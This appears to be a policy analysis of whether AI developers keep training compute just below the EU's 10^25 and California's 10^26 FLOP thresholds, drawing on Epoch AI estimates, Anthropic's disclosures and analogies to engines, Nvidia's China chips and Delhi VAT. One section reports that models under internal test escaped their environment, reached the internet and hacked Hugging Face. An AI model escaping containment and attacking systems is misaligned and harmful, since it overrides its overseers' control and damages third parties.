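Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 10 percent below the EU threshold. The developer can check the figure by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Nvidia's H100 chip has a top speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s. At half that speed, 10,000 of them would finish the training run in 21 days.

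The developer then uses reinforcement learning. The model generates 5 trillion tokens of answers, and the developer trains it on the best tenth. Generating the answers takes only two operations per parameter per token, because the parameters are not adjusted during this step.

| Stage | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Writing the answers | 2 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^12 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
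| Training on the best tenth | 6 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^11 | 0.3 × 10^24 |
| Total | | 10.3 × 10^24 |

The total is now 3 percent above 10^25. If the developer counted only the answers it kept, the middle line would fall to 0.1 × 10^24 and the total to 9.4 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. The Commission's treatment of synthetic data supports the higher total because it includes discarded samples. An outsider who knew only the parameters and the pretraining tokens would calculate 9 × 10^24 and wrongly conclude that the model was below the threshold.

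The 30 percent margin matters even more, because a provider that honestly estimates 9.4 × 10^24 could have a true total anywhere from 6.6 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25. To be sure of staying below the threshold, it would need an estimate of no more than 7.7 × 10^24. The same margin on a 50 cc engine would be 15 cc in either direction.

### How well a developer can plan

A developer has good control over the amount of compute used in pretraining. It chooses the number of parameters and tokens in advance and can stop a run at any point. If chips break down, the run takes longer, but the number of useful operations hardly changes. The AI Act's preamble similarly says that developers can know whether a model will cross the threshold before its training is complete, because they allocate their computing resources beforehand. The European Commission therefore expects an estimate before pretraining starts.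 If the estimate exceeds 10^25 operations, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. If not, the provider must keep tracking the total.

The later stages are harder to predict. A developer may continue reinforcement learning for as long as the model keeps improving, or decide months after release to train it further. A developer that wanted to stay below 10^26 throughout a model's life would have to leave room for this, perhaps by using only 7 × 10^25 for pretraining.

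AI models might therefore bunch less sharply than engines. An engineer can stop at 49 cc because nobody will enlarge the engine after it is sold. A cautious AI developer might stop at 6 × 10^25 or 8 × 10^25, and its model would then be hard to tell apart from one whose developer had never thought about the threshold. Only developers that keep exact counts and are confident about their later plans could bunch sharply at 9.8 × 10^25.

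### What crossing the line costs

The burden of Brazil's car tax grew with every car sold, but complying with the duties on AI models costs about the same however many customers a model has. Suppose that complying with SB 53 costs a hypothetical $6 million a year. That would be 1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $600 million, and 0.03 percent for one that earns $20 billion. The incentive to stay below the compute threshold should therefore be strongest for small developers, but California exempts them from the most demanding duty.

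Much of the burden under SB 53 also falls on the developer as a whole rather than on each model. Once a large developer has trained one model above 10^26, it needs a safety framework, and keeping its next model below the line would spare it little more than the report on that model. Developers that have never crossed 10^26 therefore have the most to gain from staying below it. The Gas Guzzler Tax, by contrast, applies to each car separately, so a carmaker gains from every model it moves past a notch.

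Developers must weigh the duties that apply above a threshold against the value of a stronger model. In *Scaling laws for neural language models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a standard measure of prediction error falls by about 3.4 percent each time compute doubles. By that estimate, cutting a run from 1.1 × 10^26 to 10^26 operations would raise the error by only 0.5 percent, while cutting it from 4 × 10^26 would raise it by 7 percent. These percentages do not translate directly into revenue, because small differences in this measure can mean large differences in what a model can do. But they suggest that even light duties could lead developers to shrink runs that would have ended slightly above the threshold, while having no effect on a developer that wants several times as much compute.

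Growth makes such a position temporary. If a developer's preferred training run is 1.1 × 10^26 operations this year and grows fourfold a year, it will be 4.4 × 10^26 next year. Makers of 50 cc mopeds faced no such pressure and could keep the same engine for decades.

Brookings reports that some observers fear a "regulatory cliff" that would encourage companies to stay just below 10^26, or to arrange their business to keep revenue under $500 million. It gives no example of a company doing either.

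The present US duties may well be too light to have this effect. Brookings itself observes that much of SB 53 writes into law what the major companies already said they did, and that Anthropic endorsed the bill partly for that reason. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same pattern across the states, where modest bills that mirror industry practice passed and stricter ones failed. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that California also lets companies design their own risk management. A developer that already tests its models and publishes the results would have to change little if it crossed the threshold, though it would become legally liable for breaking its promises. A company that had made no promises would have to change more.

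The EU's duties are heavier, but they do not depend only on the 10^25 threshold. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if it is capable enough, so a smaller run does not guarantee that a provider avoids the duties. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission will consider how far the model exceeds 10^25, so this argument has a better chance for a run slightly above the threshold than for one far above it. The duties continue to apply while the Commission decides.

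A developer that wanted to stay below a threshold could make the training run smaller, use a method that gets more capability from each operation, or count its compute differently. A smaller run corresponds to the shrunken engine in the theory of notches. A more efficient method is closer to Volkswagen's turbocharged Gol, which gained power without gaining displacement. Different counting, like a better result in a fuel-economy test, could change the official figure without changing the product. Because compute is expensive, developers also have commercial reasons to shrink runs and improve methods, and honest developers can disagree about how to count.

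### Nvidia's chips for China

AI chips are a clear case of design under a numerical limit. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that reached two limits at once. The first was a performance score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in the values the chip works on. The second was a rate of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 was restricted because it performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit values, for a score of 4,992, and exchanges data at 600 GB/s.

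In November 2022 Nvidia confirmed that it was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same score but exchanged data at only 400 GB/s. It changed the newer H100 in the same way to make the H800. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the data-rate condition, which brought both chips under the restriction. It also added a limit of 2,400 on the score for many data-centre chips, depending on their performance per unit of chip area. Nvidia responded with the H20 for data centres and a slower version of its RTX 4090 graphics card.

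| Chip for China | Limit avoided | Ordinary chip | Chip for China's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 600 GB/s | A100: 600 | 400 |
| H800 | 600 GB/s | H100: 900 | 400 |
| RTX 4090 D | Score of 4,800 | RTX 4090: about 5,285 | about 4,708 |
| H20 | Score of 2,400 | H100: about 15,800 | 2,368 |

The H20 was 1.3 percent below its limit, closer than a 49 cc engine is to 50 cc. Even without a histogram, the evidence that Nvidia deliberately designed chips to stay under the limits is strong, because it sold faster versions elsewhere and brought out new designs when the limits changed. In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for the H20 too.

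The burden was also much greater, because a chip above the limit needed an export licence that the government would probably refuse. Nvidia therefore stood to lose all its Chinese sales of that chip. Its response shows that an AI company will design a product to fit a numerical limit when a whole market depends on it, but doesn't show that developers would shrink a training run to avoid publishing a report. The chip limits also don't cap training compute, since a developer can use more chips or run them for longer.

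### The dispute over 10^25 in the United States

The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, June 2026) proposes that federal duties begin at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. They would apply only to developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would have to test for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control, publish a risk report at least every six months and give an independent evaluator access to their best models. The framework also sets out ways for a government agency to block unsafe models.

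Anthropic based the scope on its understanding of how much training a potentially dangerous model requires. It expects that amount to fall and suggests that a capability threshold may eventually be better. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had supported the state transparency laws, but in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) he argued that the risks had become definite enough for binding tests, like those for aircraft.

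A draft bill by Anthropic leaked in October. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that it would let the government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the 10^25 compute threshold and predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

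Safety advocates attacked the draft from the opposite side. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. Anthropic then said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

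The argument resumed after Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called for federal legislation that would include audits and limits on the pace of development. On 30 November, Sacks replied that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP was about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP used to train leading models. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that smaller developers would struggle with compliance costs that richer laboratories could easily absorb.

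Sacks is right that a small company can now afford a run of 10^25 FLOP. With H100 chips at half their top speed and an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $11 million, not counting staff and experiments. A threshold based only on compute would cover many startups. The dollar tests in Anthropic's framework would exclude most of them, so the objection is much stronger against a bill without such tests. Cesar Fernandez, who leads Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a startup with $500 million in annual revenue. WIRED replied that a handful of promising startups arguably could meet the thresholds, given the billions it now takes to build a competitive model.

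Distance from the frontier is a weaker argument. A model does not become less dangerous because others have overtaken it, and better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, as McCandlish said, a threshold of 10^26 also excludes many models from a leading company. But none of this shows that 10^25 is the right threshold, and Anthropic's framework gives no calculation that leads to it.

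A lower US line would also change who had a reason to bunch. A developer planning a run of 10^27 would have to give up 99 percent of it to get below 10^25, and no plausible set of duties would make that worthwhile. Only companies planning runs slightly above 10^25, with enough revenue or spending for the rules to apply, might adjust. Those that sell in Europe already face a threshold at 10^25.

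## What is known of training runs near 10^25 and 10^26 operations

Most leading developers keep the training compute of their models secret, so nobody can draw a histogram of AI models as exact as the one Sallee and Slemrod drew from fuel-economy ratings. The closest substitute is a list of estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI, whose database holds more than 3,700 models. In December 2026 Anthropic made a statement about its own models, but did not give the total training compute of any single model.

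### How Epoch AI makes its estimates

Epoch AI searched for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by reviewing recent releases from seven companies with enough hardware for such runs: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. It also checked the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. For lesser-known developers, it looked for models that scored as well on standard tests as models trained with roughly that much compute.

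If a developer has published the number of parameters and tokens, or the hardware and the length of the run, Epoch AI calculates the total from those. If not, it usually infers the total from benchmark scores:

1. Collect the scores of models with known training compute and of the model in question.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve that relates training compute to the score.
3. Read the unknown model's compute off each curve and take the median.

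Epoch AI tested this method by leaving out models with known training compute and estimating their compute from the other models. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent range from 1.1 to 5.0. The method placed two models above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP when their actual compute was below it. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the estimate based on its scores was 1.5 × 10^25. Meta's Llama 3 70B took 6.3 × 10^24, and the estimate was 2.0 × 10^25.

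The method also becomes less reliable as training improves. A new model that gets more capability from each operation scores like an older model trained with more compute, so the curves overestimate its compute. For this reason, Epoch AI did not apply the method to Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro. It also left out "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, which raise their scores by working through a problem at length before they answer.

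### Models within a factor of three of the thresholds

Epoch AI counted 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, the newest from about mid-2025. Only two had estimates above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26). For eight others, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Epoch AI gave no number, only a judgement that they probably exceeded 10^25. It put another 22 models below 10^25 but could not confidently rule out a higher figure.

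The table lists the models whose figures are within a factor of three of either threshold. The unit is 10^25 FLOP, so the EU threshold is 1 and California's is 10.

| Model | Training compute (10^25 FLOP) | Source of the figure | Epoch AI's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.63 | Used as a known value in the accuracy test | – |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.79 | Used as a known value in the accuracy test | – |
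| Inflection-2 | 1.0 | **Disclosed by the developer** | High precision |
| Inflection-2.5 | 1.0 | Developer's comparison with GPT-4, adjusted | Low precision |
| Aramco Metabrain | 1.1 | Parameters and data | Low precision |
| Mistral Large | 1.1 | Training cost | Low precision |
| Pangu Ultra | 1.1 | Parameters and data | High precision |
| GLM-4 | 1.2 | Parameters and data | High precision |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 | Benchmarks | Low precision |
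| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6 | Benchmarks | Low precision |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 | Parameters and data | High precision |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 | Hardware and training time | Low precision |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 | Hardware, benchmarks and earlier model | Low precision |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.2 | Benchmarks | Low precision |
| Doubao-pro | 2.5 | Parameters and data | High precision |
| Grok-2 | 3.0 | Hardware, training time and company statements | High precision |
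| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 | Training cost | Low precision |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 | Benchmarks | Low precision |
| GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 | Benchmarks | Low precision |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 | Benchmarks | Low precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 | Parameters and data | High precision |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 | Comparison with other models | Speculative |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 | Benchmarks and hardware | Low precision |
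| Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2 | Parameters and data, while still in training | High precision |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 | Benchmarks | Low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15 | Comparison with other models | Speculative |

Six models on Epoch AI's list have estimates of 1.0 to 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just above the EU threshold, where bunching would leave a gap. But Epoch AI was looking for models above 10^25, so the list omits most models below the threshold and cannot show whether more of them are clustered there.

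One of the six, Inflection-2.5, is also there by assumption. Its developer, Inflection, said that training it took 40 percent of the compute used for GPT-4, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 operations by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI raised the figure to 10^25 because Inflection-2.5 outperformed Inflection-2, for which Inflection had reported 10^25. A bunching estimate at the EU threshold would depend heavily on such decisions.

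The models on the list predate both the EU's duties and SB 53, so they mostly show the market before these rules rather than how developers responded to them. They are an imperfect baseline, since developers already knew of the EU threshold in 2024 and the US executive order had used a 10^26 threshold.

### The forecast of models above 10^26

In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* predicted about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A model counts as notable if, for example, it is highly cited, widely used, expensive to train or the best at some task. Each new training run counts once, so R1, which DeepSeek made from V3, does not count separately.

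The researchers first used investment, hardware prices and training time to project the size of each year's largest training run, which grew by a factor of 4.6 a year. They then assumed that other models would be distributed below the largest one much as they had been from 2010 to 2024. Finally, they projected the number of notable models, which had been growing by 18 percent a year, and drew that many models at random from the distribution.

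None of these steps allows for developers who deliberately stay below a legal threshold, but the forecast is too uncertain for a shortfall in models above 10^26 to reveal such avoidance. For the start of 2027, it ranges from about 10 models in a cautious scenario to 80 in an aggressive one. The low figure could result from weaker investment and fewer companies at the frontier, even if no developer were avoiding a threshold.

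Coverage is also uneven. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them were notable. As the largest runs grow, models near 10^25 and later 10^26 will become less likely to attract attention, so a gap in the data near those levels may only mean that nobody recorded the models there.

### Anthropic's disclosure

McCandlish's statement of 4 December 2026 covers most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Anthropic made a similar statement the same day in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an article by its chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026). backslashN quotes the article as saying that the models in many cases used "considerably less" than 10^26 FLOP.

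According to IT之家, McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses. He argued that compute tracks frontier progress less closely than people expect, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. As AI systems take over more algorithm research, progress could speed up even if training runs hardly grow. He therefore wanted regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of single runs. He acknowledged that publishing the information put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, but thought the issue was important enough to justify it.

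Anthropic had described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and in June 2026 it proposed 10^25. McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, and he called this outcome reasonable. The company cannot see its competitors' figures, but it believes it trains more efficiently than they do, so more of its models would fall between the two thresholds.

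A company that had shrunk its models to avoid the duties at 10^26 would have little reason to ask for a threshold ten times lower. But Anthropic already did much of what the state laws require, so it may not have found the duties burdensome. It also had an interest in showing that 10^26 misses capable models, since Sacks had attacked its proposed threshold four days earlier.

The word "most" also allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in backslashN's thread, noted that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 FLOP without contradicting the statement. He thought Opus 5.5 had probably exceeded that threshold too, but expected Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, to be below it.

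If Nesov is right, Anthropic already has models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so California requires it to have a safety framework. Keeping its other models below the threshold would then do little to reduce its obligations.

The disclosure is surprising mainly because training compute had been growing so quickly. Anthropic told a writer, whose note Willison (2025) published in March 2025, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger. Epoch AI estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. At the fourfold annual growth that Heim and Koessler described, its successors would have passed 10^26 by the end of 2025 and reached about 4 × 10^26 by the end of 2026. Most Claude models apparently fell below that trend.

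### How one outside estimate changed

Nesov had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 family with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After the disclosure, he worked out what would have to change if the true figure were a quarter of that. The table combines his assumptions with the formula 6 × parameters × tokens.

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in use | 650 billion | 450 billion |
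| Tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Total tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Pretraining compute | 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Hardware, in H100 chips | 50,000 | 25,000 |

The compute falls by a factor of four but the number of chips falls only by a factor of two, because an H100 performs half as many operations per second on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones. An outsider who knew exactly how many chips a company had used and for how long, but not the number format, could still be wrong by a factor of two about the number of operations.

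Nesov had based his earlier guess at the model's size partly on Anthropic's profit margin from serving customers, since a larger model costs more to run. That guess assumed that the chips serving customers achieve 60 to 70 percent of their potential. He now thinks a figure of about 40 percent is more likely, which would imply a smaller model at the same margin.

The revised figure is 73 percent of the Californian threshold, but it is not evidence that the models are that close to it. Nesov chose a fourfold reduction to make his estimate fit the disclosure, and a tenfold reduction would also have fitted. His figure covers only pretraining, while Anthropic's includes reinforcement learning. If training after pretraining took more than about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, the total would again exceed 10^26.

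### The intrusion at Hugging Face

McCandlish gave an example of what a rule based only on the 10^26 threshold can miss. In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that none of these incidents triggered SB 53 and that OpenAI disclosed its own without being required to.

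McCandlish attributed the gap in the law to the compute threshold, but other accounts suggest different reasons. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the intrusion did not meet the law's "reporting threshold". That could refer to the seriousness of the harm rather than to compute. OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, which suggests the law did not cover the incident because the company had not yet released the models.

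OpenAI's models may also have been well above 10^26. Sacks put the leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP. If that is right for the two that escaped, the compute threshold cannot be why they did. That explanation would be more plausible for Anthropic, since most of its 2026 models were below 10^26.

California published a report on its AI safety laws in November 2026. Its main recommendations, listed in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, and wider reporting of incidents. These changes could close the gap whether the law missed the incident because of the models' size, their stage of development or the amount of harm, so they do not confirm McCandlish's explanation. The role of the compute threshold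 remains uncertain.

### Better algorithms

Developers may have trained frontier models with less than 10^26 FLOP because they no longer needed more. Nesov guesses that methods that became available in 2026 give about three times as much capability per operation. A model that would have taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP with the old methods would then take about 10^26, which would put it at the threshold even if its developer had not aimed for it.

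The clearest evidence of better training methods is the pretraining loss of 13 models, which OpenAI published in November 2026. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

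Larger runs alone can hardly explain this. If fourfold annual growth in compute caused all of the earlier decline, then making the loss fall seven times as fast with unchanged methods would have required compute to grow by a factor of 4^7, or about 16,000, each year. Other improvements must therefore have contributed, but they may not all have been better algorithms. OpenAI measured the loss on its own computer code, so training on more code of a similar kind would also have lowered it.

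*My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80 percent of overall AI progress to algorithmic progress. This is an informed guess rather than a measurement, but it agrees with McCandlish's account.

Compute still mattered for some of the strongest models. Claude Mythos Preview was a large advance on Anthropic's earlier models. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research and interviewed the researchers to confirm this. *Over eight months of progress in two* argues that a larger training run was probably another factor. If so, Anthropic did not avoid larger runs in general and used one where it wanted the largest gain.

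### Reinforcement learning and experiments

Developers have also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which can improve a model without a new pretraining run. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

The wider trend is similar. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on an index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. Growth sped up in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared and leading developers began to focus on reinforcement learning. This timing is consistent with reinforcement learning having contributed, but it doesn't show how much, because other things also improved in those years.

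SB 53 counts compute used for both pretraining and reinforcement learning, as does Anthropic's figure, so moving compute from the first to the second does not by itself lower the total. The shift could explain a total below 10^26 only if an operation used for reinforcement learning now improves a model more than one used for pretraining, so that the developer can stop sooner. The comparison of GPT-4o and o3 does not show this, because it does not include how much compute OpenAI used for reinforcement learning.

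Experiments use the same chips as the final training run, but most of their compute doesn't count toward the legal total. A developer with enough chips for 3 × 10^26 operations might use two-thirds of those operations to test new methods and the rest to train the final model. The model's legal total would then be 10^26, a third of the compute used to develop it.

This is a plausible explanation for Anthropic's figures, since finding better algorithms takes many experiments, but there is little direct evidence that the share of compute used for experiments has grown. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three measures that the company wants the public to be able to follow. Tracking this measure over several years could show whether the share has grown, which a single snapshot cannot.

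### The cost of serving a large model

A developer pays to train a model once and to run it each time someone uses it. With Nesov's revised figure of 450 billion active parameters, generating each token takes about 9 × 10^11 operations. Pretraining such a model would take as many operations as generating 81 trillion tokens. If 100 million people each received 10,000 tokens a day, serving them would have used more compute than pretraining after 81 days.

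Doubling the number of parameters would double the cost of each of those answers. A company with many customers therefore has a reason to keep its models small, which also limits training compute if the amount of data stays the same. But the company can compensate for the smaller size by training on more tokens, which raises training compute. Nesov believes that developers have done this with several recent models. The cost of serving a model is thus a good explanation for limited parameter counts, but a weaker one for training compute below 10^26 operations.

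The evidence is also indirect. Nesov inferred the size of the Opus models from profit margins and an assumption about how efficiently the chips run, and he recently revised both the assumption and his size estimate. Better algorithms have the most support of the commercial and technical explanations, based on OpenAI's loss figures and McCandlish's account.

### The shape of the distribution

Epoch AI's estimates become sparser towards the largest runs. Each row in the table below covers a range of compute twice as wide as the row before, so the rows have equal length on a logarithmic axis.

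| Training compute | Models with an estimate |
|---|---|
| 1.25 to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 6 |
| 2.5 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 7 |
| 5 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP | 4 |
| 1 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 1 |
| 2 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP | 0 |
| 4 to 8 × 10^26 FLOP | 1 |

A model at exactly 5 × 10^25 is counted in the row that begins at that value. All four models in that row have estimates of 6.4 × 10^25 or less, so none falls between that figure and 10^26. GPT-4.5, the closest, is proportionally as far below 10^26 as a 32 cc engine is below a 50 cc limit. There are fewer models above 10^26, as one would expect near the frontier of a growing technology, where only a few companies can afford the largest runs.

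These figures cannot rule out bunching, because their errors are too large. Suppose ten developers had all stopped at 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the 10^26 threshold. Errors of a factor of 2.2 in either direction would spread the estimates from about 4.5 × 10^25 to 2.2 × 10^26, so they would fall on both sides of the threshold with no sharp peak below it.

Anthropic knows its own training totals, but its statement gives only an upper limit. A developer trying to stay below the 10^26 threshold might stop at 9.8 × 10^25, or at 8 × 10^25 for a safety margin. Stopping at 3 × 10^25 would leave 70 percent of the compute below the threshold unused and bring no further legal benefit under SB 53. The Claude models that took "considerably less" than 10^26 operations are therefore poor candidates for strategic bunching. The statement does not show whether any of the others were just below the threshold.

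The European Commission should have more precise figures, including a total for each new Claude model on the European market that took between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP to train. But it allows a 30 percent margin of error, so a model reported at 8 × 10^25 could have taken just under 10^26 or slightly more.

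## How to tell strategic bunching from coincidence

Even exact compute totals for every model would not show why one lies just below a threshold. Likewise, an engine's size doesn't show why its maker chose it. Royal Enfield was building engines just under 350 cc before India taxed larger ones more heavily. To separate strategy from coincidence, a researcher can look for a gap above the threshold, a change when the rule changes, similar pile-ups at placebo thresholds (values where no rule applies), differences between firms that the rule binds and firms that it doesn't, and records of what firms intended.

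### A gap just above the threshold

Strategic bunching leaves a gap just above the threshold, while a merely popular number should also draw products from below it.

An empty range counts as a gap only if products reappear beyond it. Otherwise, it may be empty because nobody can build or afford anything larger. Honda's small motorcycles pass this test, since the line-up jumped from 49 cc to about 110 cc. Brazil's published sales shares are too coarse to test this way.

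Training runs show no visible gap just above 10^25 operations. Six models on Epoch AI's list have estimates of 1.0 to 1.2 × 10^25, and Epoch AI also describes the language model Yi-Lightning and Meta's video generator Movie Gen as slightly below the threshold. But any gap would probably be narrow. If developers were willing to trim a run by at most 20 percent, the gap would end at 1.25 × 10^25, and errors in the estimates, which are often off by a factor of two, would hide it.

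Bunching below the 10^26 threshold is hard to identify because there are few known models above it for comparison. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 has only two models with estimates above the threshold, perhaps because developers were only starting to train models that large. Sacks's figure of roughly 10^27 for leading models, reported by EconoTimes, suggests that more models are now above it. But this is a single round number for a whole group, and a researcher would need each model's total.

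### A change when the rule begins, moves or ends

Strategic bunching should appear after a rule is announced, move with the threshold and fade after repeal, whereas bunching at a number that is popular for other reasons should stay where it is. Japan's kei cars fit the strategic pattern, because each time the limit rose, their engines grew to just below the new one.

Other things may change in the same year, which weakens the test. *Red Tape?* (Luksic and Mittal, 2019), a study of VAT in Delhi, is a good model because the government abolished some thresholds a year before another. The study used five years of tax returns from about 300,000 firms. How often a firm had to file depended on the turnover it had declared the year before.

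| Declared turnover | Returns a year, 2010/11 and 2011/12 | 2012/13 | 2013/14 and 2014/15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 million rupees (about $15,000) | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 to 5 million | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 to 50 million | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Above 50 million (about $770,000) | 12 | 12 | 4 |

No other regulation began at these thresholds, so firms had only the extra returns and earlier payments to avoid. Luksic and Mittal applied Kleven and Waseem's notch method, with bins of 30,000 rupees at the two lower thresholds and 300,000 at the top one. They found these excess masses, in bins' worth of firms:

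| Threshold | 2010/11 | 2011/12 | 2012/13 | 2013/14 and 2014/15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million rupees | 0.50 | 0.28 | No bunching | No bunching |
| 5 million rupees | 0.34 | 0.43 | No bunching | No bunching |
| 50 million rupees | 2.60 | 2.98 | 1.87 | No bunching |

Heaping at round numbers can't explain why the bunching disappeared after the repeal, because one million was still a round number. A general change in how firms reported their sales is also an unlikely explanation, because in 2012/13 the bunching ended at the two abolished thresholds but continued at the third.

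In the last year before each repeal, firms gained nothing by staying below the threshold. Turnover in 2012/13, for example, would have set the filing frequency for 2013/14, when everyone filed quarterly. Firms that stayed below 50 million rupees in 2012/13 probably did not know that the rule was about to end, though the lower estimate for that year could mean that some did. Anyone studying AI models would likewise need to find out when developers learned of a rule, which may be long before it takes effect.

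Luksic and Mittal took the larger estimates at the top threshold as evidence that larger firms had higher compliance costs. This evidence is less convincing than the timing, because the bins there were ten times as wide. In 2010/11 the excess mass corresponded to 780,000 rupees of turnover at the top threshold and 15,000 at the lowest, about 1.5 percent of each threshold. At the middle threshold it was only 0.2 percent.

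The firms seem to have changed their reports more than their business. Retailers, wholesalers and manufacturers bunched to a similar degree, although a shop can stop selling for a few weeks much more easily than a factory can stop producing. Firms just below 50 million rupees also declared unusually little in the last quarter of the tax year and relatively more in the next quarter. The later gain was smaller than the earlier shortfall, so some sales were probably never declared. Luksic and Mittal acknowledged that they had no data on actual production, which would have settled the matter. They also did not account for the relationship between a firm's turnover in one year and its turnover in the next.

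The bunching cost the government up to 8.3 percent of the VAT paid by firms just below a threshold. But filing more often did not raise VAT as a share of turnover. The government lost at most about $60 for each firm that the top threshold spared from monthly returns, and Luksic and Mittal thought monthly filing would have cost these firms more.

In Delhi, paperwork alone was enough to make firms bunch, so AI laws could cause bunching without imposing a tax. But a Delhi firm could stay below the threshold by delaying sales until the next year, when its turnover started again from zero. Training compute accumulates over a model's life, so a developer that postpones part of the training still crosses the threshold when it resumes.

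The history of the 10^26 threshold looks a little like Delhi's, since about a year passed between the end of Biden's executive order and the start of California's law. However, few developers were close enough to the threshold to respond. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, put the number of publicly available models above 10^26 at two in April 2025. They also describe the AI Diffusion Framework, a rule the Biden administration issued in its last days, which used the same number, so 10^26 still had legal significance just after Trump revoked the order.

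Public release dates offer another test. If developers found the EU's duties burdensome, some should have rushed to release models in July 2025 to get the two extra years that the law allows existing models, and releases should have slowed afterwards. This pattern would show that they wanted to avoid the duties, but not that they would shrink a training run to do so.

### Placebo thresholds

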